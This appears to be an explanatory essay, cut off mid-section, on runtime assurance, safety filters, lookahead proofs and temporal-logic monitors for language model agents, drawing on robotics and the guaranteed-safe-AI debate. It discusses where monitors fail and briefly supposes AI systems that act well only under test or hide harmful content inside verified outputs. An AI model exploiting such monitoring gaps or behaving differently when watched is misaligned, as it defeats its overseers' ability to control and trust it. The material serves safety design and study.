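# Explicit constraints and hierarchical control as safety mechanisms for language model agents

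## What robotics offers for controlling language model agents

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next. Some agents use other foundation models, which are trained on very broad data that may include images as well as text. Agents' actions range from shell commands and web requests to movements of a robot arm, so a mistake can delete a file or knock over a bottle as well as produce a bad answer. Engineers faced a similar problem earlier with robots and aircraft, whose controllers had become too complicated to verify. They often put a simpler safety system around the complicated controller, and researchers are now trying the same arrangement on agents.

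### The agent loop

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds a prompt from the request, a list of available tools and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the model requests a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model ends the turn by returning a message.

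*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies explicit constraints to a robot arm that has to move an object without touching an obstacle, such as a mug or a wine bottle. An image-segmentation model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the language model proposes a route as a series of waypoints. A program outside the language model then checks whether the route enters the obstacle's box, allowing for the gripper and anything it holds. If it does, the language model has to propose another route. Otherwise, the arm moves. If the arm gets stuck or comes closer to the obstacle than planned, it halts and the language model plans again from that position.

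Both systems run in a closed loop, where the agent observes the result of each action and that result shapes the next one. The sequence of states and actions is the agent's trajectory. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey by a different Xu, splits the loop into five steps: the agent observes its environment, retrieves what it needs from memory, proposes an action, validates it and executes it. Validation matters most here, but a basic loop can run without it.

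### Rules in training, in the prompt and in a separate program

A developer might want a robot arm never to touch a particular bottle, or a coding agent never to write outside one folder. Each of these is a constraint, a condition that must hold whatever the task. The developer can train the constraint into the model, write it in the prompt, or have a separate program check actions against it.

Training shapes a model's general tendencies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces or supplements some of those judgements with written principles, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, credit these methods with making models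 more helpful and better at refusing bad requests. They object that training examples are only a sparse sample of the situations an agent can meet in use, so training lowers the rate of bad behaviour without setting an upper bound on it.

A rule in the prompt takes less work to add and only seconds to change. For example, Codex's harness inserts a message that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when to ask for permission. But the model reads that message as part of the prompt and may not follow it. In the robot study by Xu and colleagues, the prompt forbade touching the obstacle, and the agent restated the rule and then broke it. Their reported gains imply that, without the added checks, the agent avoided collisions in about 34% of simulated episodes and completed the task in about 50%.

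This failure is striking, but it is only modest evidence about prompts in general. The paper attributes it to the length of the conversation, since the rule is tens of thousands of tokens (units of text) back by the time the arm nears the obstacle. It also says the model had no concept of a route that clears an obstacle. An agent that cannot plan such a route will collide however prominent the rule is. The figures rose to 91.9% and 81.2% with the full harness, but the harness helps with planning as well as providing a check, so the improvement does not measure the effect of the check alone.

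A specification is a constraint written precisely enough for a program to check. A monitor is a program that checks states or proposed actions against the specification while the agent runs. In runtime enforcement, the monitor's verdict can block, change or replace an action before it takes effect.

Only a program that checks tool calls before the harness executes them can stop an action the model has already chosen. Training and prompting change how likely the model is to choose an action, so they no longer affect a tool call once the model has produced it. If the call deletes a folder, nothing happens to the folder until the harness executes the call, so a program can still refuse it. A developer could also prompt the model to review its own call, which may catch some errors, but the review is another choice by the same model, and it prevents nothing unless the harness waits for the answer.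 Ramnauth and colleagues make a related distinction between detecting a violation and preventing one: a classifier can flag a violation, but somebody still has to write the rule that determines what happens next.

A check in the right place can still be incomplete or unreliable. Codex runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools that the user connects from elsewhere, which Bolin says are responsible for their own guardrails. *LEASH* (2026) proposes a set of gates for robots run by foundation models. Each gate can stop an action, but it uses a decision model rather than a geometric test to review the proposal in its visual context, and that model can misjudge the action.

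### Three ideas from robotics

The explicit constraints relevant here come from what control engineers call runtime assurance. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g above Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce the usual parts of such a system: a primary controller (here the pilot), a monitor, and a backup controller that replaces or modifies the primary's commands when safety requires it.

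The monitor and the backup do not depend on how the primary controller works, so it can be a person or a neural network. Engineers can verify them once and keep them when they replace the primary controller, and the verification does not get harder as that controller grows more complex. This is the main reason the design is attractive for language models, which nobody can verify line by line and which developers replace every few months.

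The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarises it, Simplex pairs a high-performance but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify, and switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. Instead of switching, other designs adjust the main controller's command as little as safety allows. The general term for these designs is a safety filter, which combines a monitor, a rule for intervening, and a fallback policy, the simpler and more cautious behaviour that takes over when the monitor rejects the agent's action. A shield is a safety filter built from a logical specification, often written in temporal logic, a formal language for expressing conditions about order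 and time, such as "never" and "not before".

To be useful, a safety constraint has to exclude states from which a violation is unavoidable, as well as the violations themselves. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but it can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore leave such states out of the safe set, which is the collection of states that count as acceptable under a specification. Engineers want this set to be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same idea to conversation, using a hypothetical assistant whose advice becomes dangerous only when somebody acts on it at the microwave. A filter would change the advice beforehand to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

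Hierarchical control comes from the layered design of robots. A task planner decides what to do and in which order, a middle layer of skills or motion planning plans the movements, and a low-level controller drives the motors. Each layer has its own constraints because each works with different information. A collision filter at the bottom will pass a collision-free movement that delivers the wrong medicine. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier runtime assurance focused on the vehicle itself, mainly on avoiding collisions and staying within the drivable area. A high-level command can pass those tests and still leave the vehicle unable to complete its checkpoints on its remaining budget.

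*LEASH* divides its gates similarly, with one for the whole task, one for each action and one for each irreversible operation. For software agents, Xu's survey recommends separating the planner from an executor with stricter permissions. Nobody has settled how the layers combine. An agent allowed to read the payroll file and to send email can leak payroll data, even though each action is permitted. Ramnauth and colleagues say that systems built on foundation models already have several layers but lack a theory of how guarantees at one layer carry over to the next.

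Closed-loop reasoning comes from feedback control, in which a controller measures the effect of its last command and corrects the next one. Agents already do this to complete tasks. Applying it to safety as well means that the monitor keeps checking during execution and the planner receives any rejection as feedback. In the robot study by Xu and colleagues, planning restarts both when the checker rejects a route and when the arm runs into trouble on a route the checker had passed. The second restart is necessary because the checker tests only for intersection with the obstacle's box and relies on an approximate measurement of the scene.

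### Judging trajectories, and separating capability from assurance

Ramnauth and colleagues, who work on social robots, turn these ideas into a general argument about foundation models. They observe that most guardrails judge one output at a time, while many failures build up over several outputs. In one of their examples, a tutoring agent starts with well-pitched explanations and drifts into advanced or repetitive ones. In another, a user tells a support agent that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the agent replies with sympathy and suggests some rest. The reply is polite and contains nothing forbidden, but it may make the user harder to help later in the conversation. A software agent can fail in a similar way if it copies a password into a temporary file and, many steps later, uploads the folder that contains the file.

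According to the paper, safety is a property of trajectories. This seems right, though enforcement still happens one action at a time, since a program can block only actions. To decide whether to block an action, the monitor needs a memory of what has happened and, for cases like the support agent, some forecast of what comes next. A moderation filter that withholds a reply before the user reads it has acted in time, so the paper's contrast between robotic shields and filters that act "after the fact" is less sharp than it sounds. Such filters usually lack a view of the whole interaction and a fallback designed in advance.

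The other half of the argument is that developers should separate capability from assurance. Developers currently expect one model to be both capable and safe in every context. In safety-critical robotics, a powerful controller runs only while a monitor certifies that the system is within known limits, and a simpler controller takes over outside those limits. Even with foundation models, practical robots are likely to keep combining learned models with classical control and reliable fallback policies, according to the survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025).

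Ramnauth and colleagues argue that better models will still need the extra machinery, because more capable models have more actions open to them and so more that needs constraining. This is a reasonable guess, but they don't measure it, and a model that follows instructions more reliably would also trigger the fallback less often. Control engineers make fairly modest claims for the separation. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller. They note that it adds cost, parts that can fail and new openings for attackers, and say that a designer who can meet the requirements with a simple controller should skip it. They also ask how the checker itself can be checked. Advocates of Simplex answer that the switching logic and the backup should be simple enough to verify, which is much harder to achieve when the checker is another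 large model.

Separating the two also changes what researchers have to report from a test. Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule of the specification, and utility is the share of tasks it completes, under whatever definition the study uses. An agent that does nothing can score perfectly on conformance, so it is useful that Xu and colleagues report a third figure alongside these two, the share of episodes in which the robot finishes the task and the obstacle stays where it was.

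### Where the analogy is weaker

An aircraft's state is a short list of numbers, such as altitude and speed, and equations predict how they will change. An agent's state is mostly text. In Codex it is a growing list of messages and tool outputs, which the harness replaces with a shorter list when it gets too long. Bolin notes that part of the replacement is an opaque encrypted item, so a monitor reading the conversation on the user's machine would miss some of what influences the model's next choice. There is also no equation for predicting what a website or a distressed person will do next. Ramnauth and colleagues accept that, as a result, a guarantee can be no stronger than the system's ability to measure the things the guarantee refers to. This measurement is much harder for some rules than others, because a program can look up exact file permissions and account balances but can only estimate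 someone's mood.

The action space is also open. A robot arm has a fixed set of joints with known limits, whereas a single shell tool accepts any command the model can write. Many different commands can delete a file, so a monitor that looks for one wording will miss others. Developers can narrow the space by offering only tools with typed schemas, which Xu treats as the main control surface for agents. These schemas have fixed fields whose contents a program can check before execution, but restricting an agent to them reduces what it can do.

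Unlike "stay 30 metres from the other aircraft", rules such as "be empathetic" and "avoid medical advice" do not translate directly into arithmetic. The same reply can support one person and harm another. A developer can have a program score each reply for empathy and set a minimum, but the monitor then enforces the score, which may be a poor stand-in for the norm. People also disagree about what the norm should be. Legal rules are often hard to formalize too, because whether an agent may share a record can depend on consent and purpose, neither of which appears in the tool call.

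Fallback policies are vague in the same way. A car can brake and an aircraft can circle, but an agent that stops halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, and silence towards someone in crisis can do harm. However, many software agents can wait, whereas the F-16 had only seconds. A coding agent can wait while a slow check runs or a person reads the request, as long as the harness pauses it before the irreversible step.

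## Safe sets, safety filters and lookahead: what the theory proves

Control engineers can prove that some systems will never break a safety rule. The proofs are mostly short, but their assumptions are hard to meet, and language model agents fully meet few of them.

### States, actions and disturbances

At each step the system is in a state s, which records everything that affects what can happen next. The agent chooses an action a. A disturbance ξ stands for whatever the agent doesn't control, such as a gust of wind, a price change or a user's reply. Together they determine the next state, s′:

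s′ = f(s, a, ξ)

Engineers call the function f the dynamics. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a deployed foundation model in these terms. Its state includes the dialogue history and the condition of its tools, and an action can be a tool call, a whole plan or a single token. The model's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Write S for the safe set. An action is admissible in state s if it leads to a safe state under every disturbance that could occur:

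A(s) = { a : f(s, a, ξ) is in S for every possible ξ }

A filter that follows this definition sets the probability of every inadmissible action to zero and leaves the others in their original proportions. Because the definition covers every possible disturbance, a one-in-a-million chance of a bad outcome is enough to exclude an action, and someone has to specify which disturbances are possible.

Suppose the system starts in S and the filter lets through only admissible actions. The next state is then in S by definition, and so is every state after it. This property is called forward invariance. Checking one step ahead guarantees it only if every safe state has at least one admissible action. If a safe state has none, then whatever the agent does there, some disturbance can push the system out of S.

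When no candidate passes, Ramnauth and colleagues have the system generate new ones or defer its response for that turn. New candidates help only if A(s) contains an action the agent hasn't yet proposed. Deferring is also an action, and the world keeps changing while the agent waits, so deferring must be admissible too.

### A purchase, a floor and a bill

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a small business. The account holds 1,000, and the owner's rule is that the balance must never fall below 500. Tomorrow the bank will debit a bill of 400, and the agent can't prevent it. Today the agent proposes a purchase of 500.

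Suppose an agent has a balance of 1,000, must keep at least 500, and has a bill of 400 due tomorrow. A one-step check allows a purchase of 500 today, because it leaves exactly 500. Tomorrow the bill reduces the balance to 100. In effect, the agent broke the rule today by moving to a state that satisfied the rule but had no admissible action. A two-step check requires 1,000 − x − 400 to be at least 500, so it allows a purchase x of at most 100.

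The owner could also keep the one-step check and change the safe set, so that a state counts as safe if the balance is at least 900 while the bill is outstanding, or at least 500 once the bank has taken the payment. Every state in this smaller set has an admissible action, namely buying nothing, and the one-step check now gives the same limit of 100. The designer can therefore do the lookahead in advance, when working out the set, or leave it to the filter at run time, but both methods require the state to include the bill.

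Uncertainty about the bill makes the filter stricter. If the bill could be anything from 300 to 450, the limit is based on 450 and drops to 50. If the owner knows only that the bill won't exceed 2,000, even buying nothing is inadmissible. That last model of the bill is correct but useless, and much of the dispute about guaranteed safety described below is over how often models will have this problem.

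Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use a similar case, a shopping assistant that must keep its user's balance above the monthly cost of living. They give each state a margin ℓ, the distance from failure, which here is the balance minus 500. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent does its best to avoid failure:

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ )

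From the starting state, the best policy is to buy nothing. The margin is then 500 today and 100 tomorrow, so V is 100, which is the most the agent can safely spend. After a purchase of 500, the margin is 0 today and −400 tomorrow, so V is −400. The states where V is zero or more form the maximal safe set, the largest set from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

The value function supplies a whole safety filter. The monitor scores a proposed action by the value it would lead to, and the fallback policy takes the action with the highest score. Such a filter is the least restrictive one that still prevents every violation, because it overrides the agent only when the agent's action would make failure unavoidable. (The intervention rule as Pandya and colleagues print it also steps in at exactly zero, so it would refuse a purchase of 100 and admit one of 99.)

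### Four ways of looking ahead

Reachability analysis finds the maximal safe set by working backwards from failure. It starts with the failure states, adds every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding them on the next step, and repeats until there are no more states to add. In the example, it starts with balances below 500 and then adds balances below 900 with the bill outstanding. Engineers have used the method in autonomous driving to work back from collisions and restrict the car's commands accordingly. The proof needs the dynamics, a bound on the disturbances and an exact description of failure, and any approximation in the calculation has to err on the cautious side. Computing power also limits the method, because a grid with 100 values for each of ten variables has 10²⁰ cells.

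A predictive filter avoids computing the whole safe set. Each time the agent proposes an action, the filter searches for a plan that begins with that action and stays safe for a fixed number of steps. If each step is a day, a five-step plan misses a bill due in thirty days. Designers therefore require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the filter finds no acceptable plan on the next step, it carries out the rest of the previous one. The designer must know the dynamics and the disturbance bound, and must work out the terminal set and its controller beforehand. The stored plan must also remain safe under every disturbance within the bound, or falling back on it does not guarantee safety.

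Control barrier functions replace the search with a single inequality. The designer finds a function h that is zero or positive on the states to stay within, all of which must satisfy the rule, and negative elsewhere. The filter admits an action only if, for every disturbance,

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

Here α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining margin the agent can use in one step. For the purchasing agent, let h be the balance minus 900 while the bill is outstanding and the balance minus 500 afterwards, so h starts at 100. With α = 0.2, the agent can spend up to 20 on the first step, which leaves h at 80, then up to 16, then up to 12.80. With α = 1, it can spend the full 100 at once. Paying the bill leaves h unchanged because the balance and the threshold both fall by 400.

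Applying the inequality t times gives h(s_t) ≥ (1 − α)^t h(s_0), which can't be negative if h(s_0) isn't. As before, the proof fails if the filter reaches a state where no action satisfies the inequality, so the designer has to show that every state with h ≥ 0 has such an action. The obvious choice of h, the balance minus 500 throughout, fails this test. Here h starts at 500, and α = 0.5 permits a purchase of 250. The bill then takes the balance to 350, making h negative. Limiting how fast h falls doesn't help if the boundary is in the wrong place. A valid h already contains the lookahead, so it is hard to find but quick to check, which suits robots' fast control loops.

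Switching to a backup, as in the Simplex architecture, relies on a recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the verified backup is guaranteed to keep the system safe. The main controller acts as long as its next action will leave the system in that region. For the purchasing agent, the backup could buy nothing, which gives the same limit of 100. If suppliers always refund returned goods before the bank takes the bill, a backup that returns them can recover from the purchase of 500, so the agent gets more freedom. The designer must know how the system behaves under the backup, what the main controller's next action will do, and that the switch will happen in time.

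All of these proofs require knowledge of what the main controller's actions do but, as with runtime assurance in general, none depends on how the controller chooses them.

### What a language model agent leaves unknown

The equation for the purchasing agent's dynamics is mostly subtraction, but no such equation exists for websites or people. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that an observer could look ahead by having a second language model play the user and generate likely replies, then reject any message that often leads towards a crisis. This could well catch bad messages, but the definition of an admissible action covers all possible replies, so sampling likely ones can only estimate the risk and cannot prove that a message is admissible.

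Developers could also replace f with a trained world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't make such a model safe to rely on. Errors can enter through observations, memory, dynamics, evaluation, execution or feedback, then spread into decisions and persist through later updates. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a filter. If a model predicts the balance correctly on 364 days of the year but misses the annual insurance premium, the balance will still fall below the floor.

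The agent also sees only part of the state. Pandya and colleagues therefore define safety over the agent's internal representation, which summarises its recent observations and actions. A decoder estimates the real state from this representation. Their main derivation treats the estimate as a single state, while a footnote gives the cautious version, in which every real state that fits the representation has to be safe. The difference matters when a web page shows a balance of 1,000 but a card payment of 60 hasn't cleared. A filter that uses the displayed balance allows a purchase of 100, and the balance ends at 440, whereas a filter that accounts for uncleared payments of up to 60 allows a purchase of only 40.

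Their recursion for computing the value also averages over what the agent might observe next, which is weaker than requiring safety in every case. Suppose the bill will be either 400 or nothing, with equal probability, and the agent finds out only after buying. A purchase of 250 leaves 750. The value is 250 if there is no bill and −150 if there is one, which averages to 50, so the purchase passes even though it breaks the rule half the time. The filters they test approximate this value by reinforcement learning, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

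The safe set is harder still to define when the rule is a social norm. In one example from Ramnauth and colleagues, a program estimates a user's frustration at 0.82 and scores the proposed reply at 0.21 for empathy. The minimum is 0.50, so the reply falls short by 0.29 and the filter rejects it. A reply scoring 0.47 falls short by 0.03, so it passes if the tolerance is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.01. Thresholds like these only approximate the true safe set. An approximation smaller than the true set would preserve safety but make the agent less useful, and a larger one would allow violations. A designer who doesn't know whether the empathy score tends to be too high or too low can't tell which kind of approximation the filter is using.

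They also sketch something close to a barrier function, which requires a tutoring agent to become gentler as a running negativity score nears its limit. To prove that the score stays within the limit, one would have to show that at every permitted score the tutor has a reply that keeps it there, whatever the pupil does next. The score can include the pupil's impatience, so an impatient enough pupil could push it over the limit on their own.

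Another option is to keep the language model out of the fast loop. In the arrangement that Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend after surveying the field, the model only adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, such as its targets and constraints, every few seconds or minutes. The controller runs every few milliseconds and keeps the old settings if a call to the model fails. Du and Chan treat a hallucination as an error δ in the settings and assume a bound on the probability that δ is large:

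P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

If the controller's commands never change by more than L times the change in its settings, an error δ in the settings shifts the command by at most L‖δ‖. With L = 2, an error of size 0.1 shifts the command by at most 0.2. Control theory has standard results for systems that tolerate small shifts.

Du and Chan call the resulting stability claim "a design template, not a theorem", and name the general lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template depends heavily on β, which someone would have to establish for each model and task. It also assumes that errors have a numerical size. This is reasonable for a target speed, but there is no useful way to measure how far off an agent was when it deleted the wrong folder.

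### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get safety guarantees for systems far more capable than today's agents, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how far the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The world model and the safety specification correspond roughly to f and S above.

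The argument for formal proof begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A million miles without an intervention is good evidence about a self-driving car only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only there. Bridge building is offered as an example of what better theory can do. Around a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. This is good evidence for quantitative models but weaker evidence for formal proof, since bridge builders also rely on estimates and generous margins.

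Dalrymple and colleagues also give a reason to model the world instead of examining the AI itself. A world model may be easier to understand than the system acting in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They leave open whether this holds in any given domain.

One of the paper's co-authors answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and counts a sound upper bound on the probability of failure as a strong guarantee, so the complaint that advocates promise a failure rate of zero is unfair to it. A more serious complaint is that any guarantee applies directly only to the model, not to the world. The critics give the example of the Perseverance rover, where verification covered the design of the onboard software but not the physical landing or a faulty transistor.

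The reply is that a model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model can guarantee that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people similarly, by specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them.

This is correct as logic, and it is how the purchasing filter handles a bill of between 300 and 450. The disagreement is about whether sound models of complicated things can be tight enough to permit anything useful. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that they can. Another, on the Alignment Forum copy of the reply, asks how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology, given that the approach is meant for systems that might manipulate people.

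Biology is the most detailed test case in the exchange. According to the reply, one could show that a virus can't infect humans without simulating a body. It would be enough to model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and to reject anything that might get in. The author accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology such proposals need amounts to a thousand years of progress, and that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. The membrane proposal requires less than a full simulation, but it is a sketch, and its author concedes that the wider defence system built around it is too hard for current capabilities. The critics have the stronger case on biology until someone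 produces a sound model that still lets useful sequences through.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two broader arguments that adequate world models are possible. The first is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair point against anyone who claims a guarantee by other means, but it doesn't show that a guarantee is available. The second is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This inference seems hasty, because the AI needs to predict the consequences of only one plan, whereas the verifier needs a model that people can audit and that covers every plan it might approve.

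Even a good model loses value over long runs. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. These are lower bounds, and a modelling error need not cause harm, but the bounds matter for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session. Testers also cannot measure ε from a test set if the agent's search for solutions leads it to states they never tried.

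Critics object that guarantees will therefore cover only short periods. Proponents accept that the achievable period is an open question and point to a version of Simplex called black-box simplex. It repeatedly verifies that, over the next couple of steps, the advanced controller will stay where the backup can recover, instead of verifying that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. This answers the objection wherever a good backup exists, but it does little for an agent about to send an email that nobody can recall, unless the filter treats sending as leaving the recoverable region.

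Both the paper and the reply recommend monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a backup if they appear. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for that. The commenter who found the modelling claims laughable thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but is wrong to call it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. The objection does show that the backup can't depend on the same model. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

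A very capable AI could also hide something harmful inside an output that passes verification. The proposed defence is to prove that the output is the only correct solution. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for some mathematical problems, but most tasks people give to agents, such as writing a report or fixing a bug, have many acceptable answers.

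Progress in AI might make all of this easier. In the year before the reply, language models' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63%. The critics agree that AI will help with proofs but say that modelling and specification are harder. According to the reply, AI assistants should help people write the models and specifications too, with experts auditing the result. It is unclear how much the assistants can speed up the auditing, and if the auditors simply trust the assistant, the guarantee depends on the assistant being right.

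The two sides disagree less about where the approach would be useful. The reply's author doesn't consider it promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Power grids, supply chains, hardware and critical software are better candidates, and a formally verified operating system kernel, seL4, already exists. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that it can replace other AI safety work and doubts that a developer who built only such tools could compete.

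Later work has tried to reduce the dependence on models written by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier results in which researchers measured the error introduced by such simplification, and others in which reinforcement learning improved a policy with a safety guarantee. If such error bounds held in deployment, developers could estimate ε instead of assuming it. However, the paper presents this as a vision, and in October 2026 Yu still wrote that the field needs measurements connecting a model's behaviour to the safety of the running system.

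## Rules as temporal logic: what a monitor can and cannot enforce

Some rules, such as a minimum bank balance, can be checked by looking at one state at a time. Many rules that companies give software agents instead concern the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening their records. Temporal logic gives these rules an exact meaning, and computer security researchers have worked out which of them a monitor can enforce.

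### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a trace, the sequence of steps in one run. It uses propositions that are true or false at each step, such as *read* for "this call reads a customer's record". The symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") combine propositions, and temporal operators refer to later steps.

| Operator | Meaning | Agent rule in English | In symbols |
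|---|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | After a fraud alert, the next call freezes the account | G (alert → X freeze) |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | The refund is eventually issued | F refund |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | The agent never deletes a backup | G ¬delete |
| p U q (until) | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | The agent sends nothing until a person approves the draft, and somebody does approve it | ¬send U approve |
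| p W q (weak until) | the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p holds throughout | The agent issues no refund before checking the policy | ¬refund W check |

Computer scientists first used LTL for programs that run forever, but an agent's session ends. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine the version for finite traces, called LTLf. It uses the same symbols, but X p is true only if there is a next step and p holds there, and F and G apply only up to the last step. A session that ends on a fraud alert therefore breaks the first rule in the table.

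Some formulas have a very different meaning on finite traces. G F save requires the agent to keep saving its work forever on an infinite trace, but only to save at the last step on a finite one. The formula G (accept → F refund), which requires a refund after every accepted return, is still useful on finite traces.

LTLf can't express some rules that a simple program could check, such as "every second call writes a log entry, whatever the other calls do". De Giacomo and Vardi point out that regular expressions, the pattern language programmers use to search text, can express strictly more than LTLf. *Sapien* (2026) builds a policy language for agents on regular expressions. A policy describes the permitted sequences of calls, and a new call goes through only if the history plus that call could begin a permitted sequence. The policy therefore blocks calls by default, whereas an LTL rule permits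 whatever it doesn't exclude.

### The authentication rule as an automaton

Suppose a customer service agent must not access a customer's records before authenticating the customer. Let *auth* mean that an authentication call has succeeded. The rule is then

¬read W auth

With U in place of W, the rule would also demand authentication from a customer who only wants to know the opening hours.

A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one step at a time, can check this formula. It starts in a state called *locked*. From there, a successful authentication moves it to *unlocked*, a call that reads a record moves it to *violated*, and any other call leaves it in *locked*. Once it reaches *unlocked* or *violated*, it stays there.

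In a compliant session, the agent searches the help pages, and the automaton stays in *locked*. The agent then tries to authenticate the customer, who mistypes a code, so *auth* stays false and the state doesn't change. The second attempt succeeds, and the automaton moves to *unlocked*. The agent then reads the record and updates an address, which the rule allows.

A violating session begins with the same search and the same mistyped code, but the agent then reads the record anyway. That third call moves the automaton to *violated*, and no later action can undo this. An enforcing monitor computes this transition before the harness executes the call, and refuses the call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system that checks LTLf rules on agents' tool calls in this way. The system removes refused calls from the monitored trace,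 so the automaton would still be in *locked* and the agent could authenticate and try again.

The automaton needs to remember only which of three states it is in, however long the session gets. In practice the monitor must also track arguments, because authenticating Alice shouldn't unlock Bob's record. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies LTL to written company procedures, such as a manual for booking business trips. The system tracks each pair of cities separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

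Plain LTL has no arithmetic either. Xiao and colleagues do the arithmetic outside the automaton and pass it only the resulting true or false values. If the refund limit is $42 and the agent proposes a $50 refund, the proposition "the amount is at most 42" is false, and the monitor rejects the call.

### Safety and liveness

The authentication rule is a safety property, meaning that any trace that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. "The refund is eventually issued" is a liveness property, meaning that any finite sequence of steps can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. An agent that has taken a thousand steps without issuing a refund might still issue one on the next step.

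Safety and liveness are technical terms and have little to do with harm. "The agent never uses semicolons" is a safety property, while "the agent eventually calls an ambulance" is a liveness property. Some rules combine the two. The formula ¬read U auth requires that no read come before authentication, which is safety, and that authentication eventually happen, which is liveness. A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a rule such as "issue the refund within five calls" is permanently violated once five calls have passed without a refund.

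The end of a session also determines whether a rule was violated, but too late to prevent the violation. Xiao and colleagues use a semantics with four verdicts for a running session: satisfied for good, violated for good, satisfied so far and violated so far. When the agent accepts a return, the verdict on the rule G (accept → F refund) becomes "violated so far", and it changes back to "satisfied so far" when the agent issues the refund. If the session ends before the refund, the violation is final.

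Anand and colleagues treat ending the session as a call named "done", and they block it while the agent still has a duty to carry out. In a session that requires a refund, this amounts to enforcing

¬done W refund

which is a safety property. The agent can no longer declare itself finished too early. It can still run out of steps, or keep trying a payment service that is down, so the monitor hasn't guaranteed the refund.

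### What a monitor can enforce

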